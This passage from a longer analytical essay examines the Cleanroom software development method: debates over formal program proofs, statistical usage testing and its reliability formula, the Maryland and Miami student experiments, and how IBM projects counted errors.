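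Each of these readers was competent and was looking for mistakes, yet the first two missed some that the next reader found. Running the program on a few lines of text would also have revealed several of the faults. An unwanted blank at the start, for example, is easy to see on a printout, but a reader can easily overlook it when reasoning about what the program does with a typical word.

*Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) proves that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors. In practice, it is hard to know when a set of tests is good enough for the theorem to apply, and running every statement, for instance, isn't enough.

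Published programs other than Naur's also contained errors. *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies* (Gerhart and Yelowitz, 1976) lists errors, inconsistencies and confusing points in a variety of published algorithms, many of which authors were using to teach formal specification and correctness proving. The list doesn't measure how often proofs are wrong, but it shows that authors missed errors even in examples meant to demonstrate how to avoid them.

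### Do program proofs get enough scrutiny?

Naur's program was short, and people found it interesting enough to read closely. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue that most program proofs will never be read that closely. They criticize formal verification, in which a long chain of small logical steps shows that a program meets its specification.

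In their view, mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. The author explains the proof to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. This process exposes mistakes, sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

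They also describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's work, neither could. A third group then obtained the American result by a different proof, and the Japanese group began to reconsider its own.

This story is a problem for any method that relies on reading. One of the two proofs had to be wrong, and motivated experts couldn't find the error. The deciding evidence was a separate proof, which a Cleanroom review doesn't normally produce.

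De Millo and colleagues argue that program verifications get no such treatment because nobody wants to read them. Verifying even a small program can take dozens of pages, and the steps are long but shallow, so readers' "eyes glaze over". They also deny that a large system can be verified by combining many small verifications. Real specifications change daily, and altering one line can wreck a program in ways that nobody predicted.

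*Communications of the ACM*, which had published the article, printed letters about it that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Several readers were delighted. One manager said he now knew why he shouldn't look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, regardless of how people vote. He compared an unverified program to a conjecture. But he also accepted the human standard of proof that De Millo and colleagues admired, and wanted the ACM to require authors to convince readers that their published programs were correct.

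W. D. Maurer, of George Washington University, answered the article point by point. He wrote that a program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and that changing one subroutine leaves most of the others' proofs intact. He also saw no need for people to read a formal verification. Programmers don't read the machine code a compiler produces, he argued, and in time they could learn to trust a verifier in the same way.

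Maurer said people do get excited about verifications. A colleague couldn't show why an 11-line sorting program stops, since its position in the list moves both up and down. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting the pairs of numbers that were out of order, and he drove back to tell his colleague. They needed to track twice that count, minus the position, plus 99. This quantity falls on every pass and can't go below zero, so the program must stop.

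In a response printed with the letters, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said that Maurer had confused algorithms with programs. People enjoy thinking about sorting, they said, but they doubted that Maurer would think as hard about a report writer in a Cobol accounting package. They also said that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as even casual testing, only testimonials from people who did verification.

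Maurer's argument about size is the stronger one, at least for sequential code. Cleanroom teams replaced verified code with its intended function for the reason he gives, and this works as long as the intended function mentions every effect that matters. The point about boredom is harder to answer. Most commercial code is dull, and a team that has to prove every structure in it can't rely on curiosity to keep people alert.

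De Millo and colleagues praised F. Terry Baker's team programming at IBM as an attempt to expose software to social processes, so they did not object to people checking each other's programs. Baker later helped to train Goddard's first Cleanroom team. Cleanroom's spoken proofs also avoid the most serious criticism in De Millo and colleagues' paper, since they are short, use ordinary language and have an audience. But they go through only the first of the checks that a mathematical proof receives. A few colleagues hear the argument once, and unless someone writes it down, no outsider can find a flaw in it 11 years later. The intended functions stay beside the code, though, so a later programmer could at least work through the proof again.

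In their 1979 article, De Millo and colleagues teased believers in verification, including the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. Hoare (1996) surveyed how large programs had become reliable and gave most of the credit to design inspection and review, targeted tests, the removal of errors from products already in use, and defensive programming. He found that formal proof had played only a small direct role, although he valued the concepts it supplied. His survey supports De Millo and colleagues' view of what happened in practice, but also the case for having people review designs.

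Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the article for a collection of 46 classic papers, although a colleague of Lewis's accused it of "polemical overreach". The charge is fair on at least one point. De Millo and colleagues predicted that an automatic verifier would never accept a real program of any size, but researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs of working systems.

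## Testing by expected use in place of unit tests

A Cleanroom team hands over code that probably still contains faults. The certification team then tests the code on a random sample of expected uses, a method called statistical usage testing, to estimate how often it will fail for customers.

Mills and colleagues base statistical testing on the randomness in how customers use a program. Every copy of the program is identical, and an input that makes it fail once will make it fail every time. But people use the program in different ways, so whether the next session reaches a fault is a matter of chance.

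### Drawing the test cases

The testers begin with a usage model, which sets out what users may do, including their mistakes, and how probable each action is. They get the probabilities from prospective customers and from the use of earlier versions. Linger gives the example of a program with four commands. The testers share out the numbers from 00 to 99 in proportion to expected use:

| Command | Share of use | Random numbers |
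|---|---:|---:|
| Update | 32% | 00–31 |
| Delete | 14% | 32–45 |
| Query | 46% | 46–91 |
| Print | 8% | 92–99 |

Each test consists of six commands. For the first test, the random numbers 29, 11, 47, 52, 26 and 94 give Update, Update, Query, Query, Update and Print. For the second, 62, 08, 39, 78, 82 and 65 give Query, Update, Delete, Query, Query and Query. A computer can produce as many tests as the team wants, and because the commands are chosen at random, nobody can favor the parts of the program that work.

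The testers run each test and compare the output with the specification. In the first test, they must work out what the two queries should return after the two updates. This can be slow because they can't pick inputs with obvious answers. They also record how long the software runs before each failure, in hours, processor time or number of transactions.

Linger draws each command independently to keep the example simple, so the four percentages don't capture customers' habits of using certain commands in sequence. Suppose the program fails whenever a Delete comes straight after a Print. In Linger's model, that happens in 0.08 × 0.14, or about 1.1 per cent, of consecutive pairs of commands. If customers always delete a record just after printing it, it happens in 8 per cent of pairs. They would see the failure seven times as often as the testers predicted, even though they use each command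 as often as in the model.

Mills and colleagues allow for this by defining usage as a probability distribution over whole histories of use. Testers then have to estimate many more probabilities, possibly for a product that nobody has used yet.

### The certification model

If the software never changed during testing, the testers could simply average the times between failures. But the developers correct it as failures come in, and each correction creates a slightly different program that runs only briefly before the next one replaces it. Mills and colleagues combine the results from all these versions with a formula:

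MTTF = M × Rᶜ

M is the initial mean time to failure (MTTF), c is the number of corrections so far, and R is the factor by which each correction lengthens the MTTF. The testers estimate M and R from the times they recorded.

Suppose M is 10 hours and R is 1.5. The MTTF is about 76 hours after five corrections and 577 hours after ten. If R were 1.1, ten corrections would raise it only to 26 hours, and the team should probably redesign the increment instead of testing it further. An R below 1 would mean the corrections were making the software worse. Lowering R from 1.5 to 1.4 halves the estimate after ten corrections, to 289 hours, and ten failures are far too few to tell 1.4 from 1.5.

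The formula would be exact if each fault caused failures 1/R times as often as the one before it, and if testers always found the most troublesome remaining fault first and developers removed it without adding another. There is no reason to expect real faults to follow this pattern. Mills and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the formula is right, and call it a "contractual basis" for certification. The buyer and seller agree in advance on the usage model, the formula, and the way to estimate M and R, so that neither can switch to a more favorable calculation after seeing the results.

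They compare this to certifying a bank's net worth. Someone establishes the bank's assets and liabilities and subtracts the liabilities from the assets, and people accept the answer even though it ignores goodwill and prospects for growth. This kind of certification works for deciding whether a seller has met a contract, but it gives the buyer less assurance about how the software will behave.

The improvement can be irregular. Butler and Finelli's NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) uses data from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan measured a program's chance of failing on each input as they removed its faults. The chance fell from 0.98 to 0.107, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and finally 0.00077.

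Butler and Finelli fit these numbers with a curve equivalent to the Cleanroom formula with R at about 4.1. The actual improvements were by factors of 9, 41, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.5. The large early gains made the curve overstate the later ones. It predicted that the next correction would reduce the chance of failure to 0.000063, a twelvefold improvement, although none of the last three corrections had halved it.

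Linger writes that for high-quality software, the estimated MTTF soon exceeds the total time spent testing. For instance, with M at 10 hours and R at 3, the formula gives an MTTF of 2,430 hours after five corrections, although finding the five faults would take only about 1,210 hours. The testers would be certifying that the software runs, on average, about twice as long before failing as the whole test lasted, on the assumption that the fifth correction raised the MTTF by the same factor as the first.

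### Adams's data and the order of discovery

The main argument for testing by expected use comes from E. N. Adams's study of IBM's products. Adams found that some faults in stable released products caused a failure about once in 18 months, and others less than once in 5,000 years. Mills and colleagues point out that removing more than 60 per cent of the errors could therefore reduce the failure rate by less than 3 per cent. Linger notes that fewer than 3 per cent of the errors caused nearly two-thirds of the failures.

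A product might have 1,000 faults that together cause 1,000 failures a year. On these figures, removing the 600 faults that cause the fewest failures would leave about 970 failures a year, while removing the 30 that cause the most would leave about 330. The number of faults corrected is therefore a very poor measure of how much more reliable the software has become.

Tests drawn at random from expected use tend to expose the worst faults first, because users run into those most often. Linger says that coverage testing, in which testers choose inputs to run particular parts or paths of the code, finds faults in no particular order. He says usage testing is more than 20 times as effective as coverage testing at lengthening the mean time to failure.

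He describes no trial in which teams used both methods on the same software, but Adams's data make a figure of that size plausible. If coverage tests were equally likely to find every fault, the first fault found by random use would cause, on average, about 15 times as many failures as the first one found by coverage tests. That assumption is weak, because a fault that breaks half of all inputs will show up in almost any kind of test, so coverage testing will also tend to find the worst faults early. Adams's data also come from products that had already been through ordinary testing, whereas Cleanroom testers receive code that nobody has run.

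Rare faults matter more when a product has many users. A fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years of use will cause one about every six months if 10,000 customers run the product continuously.

The MTTF gives every failure the same weight, whether the program misprints a heading or fails to shut down a nuclear reactor. Tests drawn at random from expected use will rarely run the shutdown code. If a command makes up one in 100,000 of those users give, 130 tests of six commands each have less than a 1 per cent chance of including it. Linger therefore recommends a separate usage model, and a separate certification, for functions that are rarely used but would do great harm if they failed. The testers then sample from emergencies alone, but they still have to imagine what kinds of emergency could arise, with little guidance from past use.

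### What a clean result proves

One IBM team of four wrote the first increment of a system software product, 0.6 KLOC of C, and it passed all 130 of its random tests. If the software has a probability p of failing each test, it has a probability (1 − p)¹³⁰ of passing them all. That comes to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/130) ≈ 0.023

If the software failed more than 2.3 per cent of the time, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 130 tests. Statisticians express this as 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most 2.3 per cent per test. This is a modest result for 600 lines, because a program that failed on average once in every 100 tests would still have a 27 per cent chance of passing them all.

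As a rule of thumb, the bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is 3/n. Showing that a program fails less than once in 1,000 tests takes about 3,000 such tests, and showing less than once in a million takes about 3 million. If the developers change the code, even to correct a trivial error, strictly speaking the count starts again, which is why Mills and colleagues wanted a formula that could carry results from one version to the next.

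The IBM team had also verified the increment, so people who trusted the review could reasonably expect fewer failures than the 130 clean tests alone could show. How many fewer depends on how good the reviewers were, which the tests can't measure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests represent real use and that the testers recognise a wrong answer. After the IBM increment passed, people used it in another environment, and the team had to change the specification once as a result. Tests that compare output with a specification can't show that the specification needs to change.

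### Software that must almost never fail

Statistical testing works well for modest targets. To show with 95 per cent confidence that software has a mean time to failure of at least 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours of simulated use without a failure. Ten machines could do that in under two weeks.

Aircraft controls and other systems on which lives depend have far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli consider a requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. That corresponds to an MTTF of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and they would need several failures for a good estimate.

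Reliability formulas like the one Cleanroom uses don't help much. Butler and Finelli generously assume that the steady improvement in Nagel and Skrivan's programs would continue indefinitely. For the program described above, they calculate that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

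Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program, run them together, and accept any answer that two of them agree on. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two would fail on the same input about three times in a million million. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers, like reviewers, tend to make the same mistakes. Showing that a particular set of versions rarely fails together would take as much testing as before.

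Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system received one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target would be only 16 days. Systems that wait for rare emergencies might come close to this. However, slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to check the answers. Digital flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them to this target would take too long.

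Littlewood and Strigini (1993) were similarly pessimistic in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of systems, but acknowledges that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing can't establish the levels of reliability that avionics requires, but questions whether the software itself has to reach them.

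### Are the remaining faults easier to find?

Mills and colleagues also justified pairing team verification with random testing by claiming that faults left after verifying code are much easier to find and fix than faults left after debugging it. If so, the weaknesses of the review would matter less, because a fairly short test would catch whatever the reviewers missed.

Their evidence comes from an early project in which developers verified about half of the product's functions and debugged the rest. The verified half accounted for a quarter of the errors and less than a tenth of the severe failures, and its errors took about a fifth as long to correct as those in the debugged half. Linger also reports on a prototype for air traffic control, in which testers found 63 errors, of which only two were severe and five required design changes.

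These numbers support the claim that the faults were easier to fix, but not that they were easier to find, since nobody knows how many the testers missed. The comparison between the two halves could also be unfair. Mills and colleagues don't explain how the project chose which parts to verify, and the verified parts may have been simpler. They were probably also better documented, because verified code has its intended functions written beside it, which would make any fault quicker to correct.

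Two faults from earlier examples show that the claim can't hold in general. Linger's loop with the faulty test x > 0 is wrong for every odd number, so random testing would expose it almost immediately. With 32-bit numbers, "t := -y" fails for one value in about 4.3 billion, so random testing would almost never find the fault. Reviewers could easily miss either fault, since careless reasoning can go wrong on common inputs or on rare ones.

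### The dispute over unit tests

A programmer who unit tested "t := -y" would have a good chance of finding the fault, because testers routinely try the largest and smallest permitted values. Such tests take little effort, and random sampling is unlikely to include them. The omission may not matter for MTTF, since ordinary users would hardly ever enter the value that triggers the fault. It could matter a great deal if an attacker knew about the fault and entered that value every time. A usage model can include mistaken use, but it is hard to assign a probability to deliberate abuse.

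Boris Beizer, who wrote textbooks on software testing, attacked the ban on unit tests in a critique for *IEEE Software*, *Cleanroom process model* (Beizer, 1997). He agreed with many of Cleanroom's practices but objected to its "continuing attack" on every form of testing except its own, and wrote that its campaign against proper unit testing had promoted "dangerous malpractice". He also pointed out that inspections, structured programming and systematic coverage testing had become mainstream while Cleanroom had not.

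A lecture slide, the University of Washington's *Counterclaims [Beizer]*, lists his other doubts. He asked whether the comparisons with other methods were fair and why reliability models should be trusted so much, especially when good models of use are hard to obtain. He predicted that Cleanroom would not spread unless it adopted modern testing.

Linger, a Cleanroom advocate, had already defended its efficiency by contrasting the few seconds that most correctness conditions need with the time it takes to prepare, run and check unit tests. This is a fair argument against replacing verification with unit tests, but Beizer objected to forbidding them. A team that has verified its code could still run a few tests on extreme values.

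Those tests wouldn't invalidate the statistics either. The certification team estimates the MTTF from its own random tests, and the estimate is equally valid whether the developers removed earlier faults by reasoning or by running the code. The ban also isn't needed to get a full count of errors, since developers could openly record their unit test results.

The remaining argument, from Hausler and his co-authors, is that programmers take more care when they can't run their own code. Some of Stavely's students skipped the verification questions anyway, so the ban on running code doesn't guarantee care. Measuring the ban's effect would require comparing teams that verified their code and then ran unit tests with teams that only verified it. Comparing Cleanroom with ordinary development can't isolate that effect, because the specifications, reviews and testers also change.

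## The University of Maryland student experiment

In the early 1980s, 15 teams of students at the University of Maryland wrote the same program, and ten of them had to do it without running their code. Richard Selby, Victor Basili and F. Terry Baker (1986) describe the experiment in *Cleanroom Software Development: An Empirical Evaluation*. The experiment is valuable because most reports of success with Cleanroom came from the people who had developed it, as the University of St Andrews' *Cleanroom experience* points out. The researchers weren't complete outsiders, though. Baker had led team programming at IBM, and Basili later co-wrote Green and colleagues' report on NASA's first Cleanroom project.

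### Two classes and one message system

Baker and Basili taught a course in software design and development. The autumn 1982 class used Cleanroom, and the autumn 1983 class used more conventional methods. Both classes first studied design, program correctness, code reading and testing, then split into teams, normally of three people. The instructors tried to balance the teams by experience and grades. On average, the students had 1.6 years of professional experience.

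Each team had six weeks to write an electronic message system that let people send and read mail and join mailing lists. The students wrote it in Simpl-T, a structured programming language. Selby and colleagues avoided Pascal and FORTRAN because some students probably knew them well and keeping the Cleanroom teams away from a working compiler would have been hard. The finished systems ranged from 824 to 2,264 lines.

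The Cleanroom teams could check their syntax but not execute their programs, so they relied on code reading, walkthroughs and inspections. The comparison teams could run and debug their code, and they also used top-down design, design reviews and functional testing. They worked roughly like the "disciplined" teams in an earlier Maryland experiment (Reiter 1978). Those teams had needed fewer program changes and runs than teams left to work as they liked, so Cleanroom was being compared with a method that had already shown some benefit.

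Both groups had independent testing. Each team planned deliveries one to two weeks apart and gave Selby its latest version each time. He had asked 11 experienced users of a university mail system how they used it, and he drew random tests from their answers. After each delivery he told the team which tests had succeeded and which had failed. He then ran 50 simulated user sessions on each team's final version.

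### The results

To measure completeness, Selby and colleagues divided the system into 16 functions. A function scored two points if it met its requirements, one if it partly met them and zero if it didn't work. The table gives the average for each group. The last two columns give p-values with and without team "e", a comparison team of one person.

| Measure | Cleanroom | Comparison | p, all teams | p, without "e" |
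|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 | 0.197 |
| Successful tests, leaving out repeated failures | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 | 0.128 |
| Successful tests, counting repeated failures | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 | 0.285 |
| Scheduled deliveries made | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.015 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups differed only by chance. Selby and colleagues calculated theirs with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the teams by score and calculates how often one group would rank so high by chance. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Only the p-value for deliveries is that low.

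The two rows for successful tests differ in whether they include sessions that failed in the same way as an earlier one. The first row excludes these sessions, and the second counts each as another failure. The second row is the better guide to reliability in use, because a failure affects users every time it occurs. In that row, the average Cleanroom system passed about 39 of its 50 sessions, and the average comparison system passed about 30. The gap is large, but the scores varied so much within each group that the evidence for it is weaker.

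Repeated failures made up a larger share of all failures in the Cleanroom systems than in the other systems. Selby and colleagues infer that the Cleanroom teams had reviewed the whole system evenly, while the other teams had concentrated on certain parts. This is plausible because programmers who run their own code usually try the popular functions first, but nobody recorded which parts the teams had reviewed.

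All ten Cleanroom teams made every delivery they had planned. Only two of the five comparison teams did, and the other three made a combined five of their 12 planned deliveries. Selby and colleagues see this as a sign of discipline. However, Cleanroom teams could find out how their programs ran only through deliveries, so they would have had more reason not to miss one than the comparison teams, who could run their programs at any time.

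The deliveries may also explain some of the other results. Selby reported on each one, so the Cleanroom teams had more rounds of independent testing. Selby and colleagues accept that this testing must have revealed most of the faults that the Cleanroom teams had overlooked. The final scores were for software that had already been tested and corrected several times, so they don't measure how many faults were left after the reviews alone.

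### How much depends on one person

The 1983 class didn't divide evenly into threes, so one highly experienced student worked alone as team "e". This student's system was one of the two weakest in the comparison group. The experiment was meant to compare teams, which is a good reason to leave the system out whatever its score. Leaving it out roughly doubles the first three p-values in the table, partly because there are then four comparison teams instead of five.

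Two Cleanroom teams each lost a member late in the project. Excluding these teams as well makes little further difference. The p-values are then 0.196 for completeness and 0.116 for successful tests without repeated failures.

Selby and colleagues also compared the best 60 per cent of teams from each group, which lowered these two p-values to 0.045 and 0.034. This comparison is much less convincing than the one leaving out team "e", because they chose the teams by their results. Removing the weakest teams reduces the variation within each group, which makes the difference between the groups look more reliable than it is.

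All these p-values are one-tailed, so they count only differences in Cleanroom's favour. Because programmers who couldn't run their code might easily have done worse, a two-tailed test, which counts differences in both directions, would be more appropriate. It would double the p-values for all 15 teams to about 0.18, 0.11, 0.27 and 0.012.

The experiment compared the two groups on 17 measures. Selby and colleagues called a difference not statistically significant if its p-value was above 0.10. If the groups had really been alike, one or two of the measures would probably have had p-values below that level. Nine did, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be chance. Some of the nine differences are unsurprising. For example, the Cleanroom teams spent less time connected to the computer (41 hours against 71) because they weren't allowed to run their programs.

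Without team "e", none of the 13 measures of the programs themselves has a p-value below 0.10. The only four other measures that do are deliveries, two measures of computer use, and the teams' own opinion of how well they had reviewed their code. With so few teams, even a substantial effect could fail to reach significance, so these results don't rule out that Cleanroom made a difference to the programs.

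### Why the groups came from different years

People sometimes try harder because they are using something new, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Selby and colleagues tried to limit it by giving everyone in a class the same method. They used Cleanroom in the first year so that the students wouldn't think anyone was comparing them with an earlier group. This probably prevented open rivalry, but the students must still have noticed that it was new to take a programming course without being allowed to run their programs.

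Under this arrangement, students were not randomly assigned to a method. The experiment compared one class with another, so anything else that changed between 1982 and 1983 could have affected every team in a class. The p-values do not account for this, because their calculation assumes that only the method and chance made the teams differ.

Selby and colleagues argue that any bias would have favoured the comparison group, because by 1983 Baker was teaching the course for the second time and the part on modular design came earlier. Selby and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the groups in professional experience, grades or knowledge of the programming language. These are fair points, but 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate difference in ability. Other biases may have favoured Cleanroom. Selby did the testing himself and must have known which group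 he was testing, and he and his colleagues described the completeness score as subjective.

Selby and colleagues didn't record how much effort the teams put in, because they wanted to see whether Cleanroom was feasible and what effects it had. This is a serious gap because the Cleanroom teams may have done better simply by working longer, and computer time doesn't measure the hours that people spent reading printouts. Selby and colleagues suggest that cheaper maintenance might make up for any extra effort, but the experiment didn't test this because nobody maintained the programs.

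### A test of reading without running

The Cleanroom students don't seem to have gone through the correctness conditions for each sequence, choice and loop. Oruganti (1992), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Cleanroom Software Development Method*, writes that the Maryland teams didn't use formal specifications or rigorous proofs, whether formal or informal. Selby and colleagues say Cleanroom's techniques include a kind of code reading close to functional verification, but don't say how carefully the students practised it.

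The experiment therefore tests the ban on running code more than it tests proof. Both groups worked from the same requirements and had the same independent tester, so the experiment is a better test of the ban than most comparisons of Cleanroom with ordinary development. But the ban also changed how the students spent their time. The comparison teams said that 39 per cent of their checking was review and the rest was testing, while the Cleanroom teams could only use review, so the results can't settle Beizer's objection to the ban.

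Even in the Cleanroom group, not everyone relied on reviewing. About half of the 28 students who finished the project said their reviews had been effective for every part of the program. Nearly a third said they had reviewed only occasionally and it hadn't contributed much. Since these students couldn't run their code either, they probably depended on Selby to find many of their faults.

The five Cleanroom teams with the least confidence in their reviews also had the five worst test results. Across the ten teams, the correlation between confidence and successful tests was 0.74, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly. Better reviewing may have produced better software, but the students answered the questions after the project, when they had already seen several of Selby's reports, and those with bad results may have decided that their reviews must have been poor.

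The Cleanroom programs contained more comments (an average of 195 against 122) and slightly simpler control flow for their length. The more successful Cleanroom teams used more procedure calls and fewer loops than the others. This would make sense if simple code was easier to check by reading, but Selby and colleagues calculated many such correlations across only ten teams, and some would have appeared by chance.

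### What the students thought of it

Of the 28 Cleanroom students, 13 missed the satisfaction of running their programs, 11 somewhat missed it and four didn't. Their answers had no connection with how good their programs were. Two said they had substantially changed their design and coding style, 15 had changed it in part and 11 hadn't changed it. Some of those 11 may have had little to change, since several students said they already used some of Cleanroom's ideas.

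Most of the students were willing to use Cleanroom again. If they were managers, eight of the 27 who answered would always choose it, 14 would choose it for certain projects and five wouldn't use it. As programmers, only four would want it for every project, while 18 would want it some of the time and five would use it only if they had to. They seem to have liked the discipline more when they imagined requiring it of others. Selby and colleagues warn that some students may have wanted to please their instructors.

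Several students found it hard to picture the user interface without seeing it, and thought their systems were less friendly as a result. A few didn't feel that random tests had checked their programs fully. Selby and colleagues suggested building a prototype of the interface before writing the requirements, adding tests that cover more of the system, and letting developers watch the independent tests without influencing them.

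### The replication at Miami University

In spring 1988 James Kiper repeated the experiment with 30 students at Miami University in Ohio, and Oruganti later analysed the results for a master's degree. Five teams used Cleanroom and five used conventional methods. They had six weeks to write almost the same message system as in the original experiment, but in the language Ada.

The comparison teams did better, completing 80.6 per cent of the system on average, against 64.4 per cent for the Cleanroom teams. They also passed more of the final tests: 91.2 per cent against 74.4 per cent excluding repeated failures, and 84.4 per cent against 66.4 per cent including them. None of these differences is statistically significant, with two-tailed p-values of 0.24, 0.32 and 0.32. The result isn't much weaker than Maryland's, which favoured the Cleanroom teams with a two-tailed p-value of 0.18.

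As at Maryland, one team had a large influence on the averages. This Cleanroom team of graduating students completed only a quarter of the system and passed six of its 50 sessions. Without it, the Cleanroom averages rise to 74.3 per cent for completeness and to 86.8 and 80.0 per cent for the two measures of successful tests, all still below the comparison group's.

The Miami experiment was better designed in some ways. Both groups took the same course at the same time, and Oruganti tested the final programs without knowing which teams had used Cleanroom. But putting everyone in one class may have encouraged the rivalry that Selby and colleagues had tried to avoid. Kiper told the students he would grade the groups separately, but some Cleanroom students still reported frustration.

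The Miami students were also less prepared for Cleanroom. They averaged about four months of professional experience, compared with 19 months at Maryland, and the Cleanroom teams had no training in reviewing code. Nearly all the students were new to Ada. Of the 12 Cleanroom students who answered a survey, six said their inexperience with Ada had slowed them substantially or made the project nearly impossible. None of the eight comparison students who answered said this. People often learn a language by running small programs in it, so the ban may have hurt most when the language was unfamiliar. Stavely's students had similar trouble when they used Perl.

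Eight of the 11 Cleanroom students who answered the survey question thought the method took more effort, although six of those eight also thought it produced better software.

The clearest difference at Miami was in the user interface. On Oruganti's index of user-friendliness, the Cleanroom systems averaged 61 and the comparison systems 85 (p = 0.07). The index was subjective, but the result fits what the Maryland students said about designing an interface they couldn't see.

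Oruganti warns against concluding from the Miami teams' poor results that Cleanroom doesn't work, because those teams used only parts of the method, without specifications and proofs. This is right, but the Maryland teams also worked without them, so their good results can't count as evidence for the full method.

Lutz Prechelt, a computer scientist in Berlin, calls the Maryland study a controlled experiment in his lectures. It had a comparison group but no random assignment, so "quasi-experiment" is more accurate. Studies of either kind were scarce. Sjøberg, Hannay and colleagues found in *A Survey of Controlled Experiments in Software Engineering* that only 103 of 5,453 articles published in leading journals and conferences between 1993 and 2002 reported controlled experiments. Oruganti had recommended further trials with more teams, proper training and one Cleanroom technique at a time,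 but nobody seems to have carried them out.

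## IBM's project reports and how they counted errors

IBM's evidence for Cleanroom comes from professional teams building real products. Linger collected the results in 1993 and reported an average of 3.3 errors per KLOC across more than half a million lines of code. The table lists seven of the IBM projects. Where he gives only an error rate, the number of errors is calculated from it.

| Project | KLOC counted | Errors found in testing | Errors per KLOC |
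|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helicopter flight software | 33 | 79 | 2.3 |
| COBOL Structuring Facility (COBOL/SF) | 52 (new code) | 179 | 3.4 |
| AOEXPERT/MVS | 107 | 274 | 2.6 |
| Language product, first increment | 21.9 | about 46 | 2.1 |
| Prototype for air traffic control | 17.8 | 63 | 3.5 |
| Device controller | 40 | about 72 | 1.8 |
| Printer application, first increment | 6.7 | about 34 | 5.1 |

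The rates in Linger's full list run from 0 to 5.1. The two rates of 0 are for very small programs, IBM's 600-line increment that passed its 130 random tests and a 1,820-line documentation system by the defence contractor Martin Marietta. The list also includes a research tool from the University of Tennessee and three NASA projects. The NASA projects account for about 40 per cent of the code and just over half the errors, so IBM's own projects average about 2.6.

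Linger labels several of the projects "partial Cleanroom". AOEXPERT/MVS didn't use the full method either, according to Hausler, Linger and Trammell's article in the Software Technology Support Center's pamphlet. Its team verified every line, but the testers didn't have time to learn statistical usage testing before the first increment arrived. They later used it to test the part that ran on workstations, about 40 per cent of the code.

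### What counted as an error

Linger counts every error found from the first run of the code until testing ends. The developers finish their review before the code is first run, so the count covers errors that the review missed and testing found.

The number depends on what counts as one error. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, explain that testers observe a failure, developers change the code, and the project counts the changes. If the developers change five places, that counts as five errors. Cobb and Mills concede that this makes errors "imprecise". They describe a 12,000-line research project in which testers found 36 failures, 20 of them caused by errors in logic. That gives 3.0 per KLOC if every failure counts and 1.7 if only the logic errors do. Linger lists what appears to be the same project at 3.0.

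The error rate depends as much on which lines are counted. COBOL/SF contained 85,000 lines, of which 52,000 were new. Linger divides its 179 corrections by the new lines only, which gives 3.4 corrections per thousand lines. This is the stricter choice, since dividing by all the lines would have given 2.1.

Errors per KLOC can also be unfair to a team that writes compact code. The first 20,000 lines of COBOL/SF had 53 errors in testing, or 2.7 per KLOC. If another team had needed the estimated 100,000 lines to do the same job and made 53 errors, its rate would have been 0.5, although its customers would have been no better off.

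A low error count may also reflect limited testing. IBM's 3490E tape drive had 86,000 lines of software and a reported 1.2 errors per KLOC. To meet a deadline, its developers sent the third increment untested to the people integrating hardware and software, who tried it with live data and found no errors. But if the 86,000 lines include that increment, as they seem to, part of the code counted in that rate never went through the usual tests.

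### Which ordinary projects to compare with

Ordinary projects often left out the errors found in unit testing and started counting at function testing, when testers check whether the assembled program does what it should. Linger says that a project reporting five errors per thousand lines of code in function testing might have reported 25 or more if it had counted from first execution.

Advocates of Cleanroom published several figures for ordinary software, and the choice among them changes the verdict:

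| Stage of an ordinary project | Errors per KLOC | Given by | Compared with Cleanroom's 3.3 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Entering unit testing | 30–50 | Linger | 9 to 15 times as many |
| Counted from first execution | 25–35 | Hausler and co-authors | 8 to 11 times as many |
| Left after unit testing | 10–30 | Cobb and Mills | 3 to 9 times as many |
| Found in function testing | 5 | Linger | 1.5 times as many |
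| At release | 1–5 | Mills | 0.3 to 1.5 times as many |

The last row isn't a fair comparison, because Cleanroom's testers found their 3.3 errors per KLOC before release and the developers corrected them. (Mills offers one to five failures as what experienced programmers expect to ship, without citing a study.)

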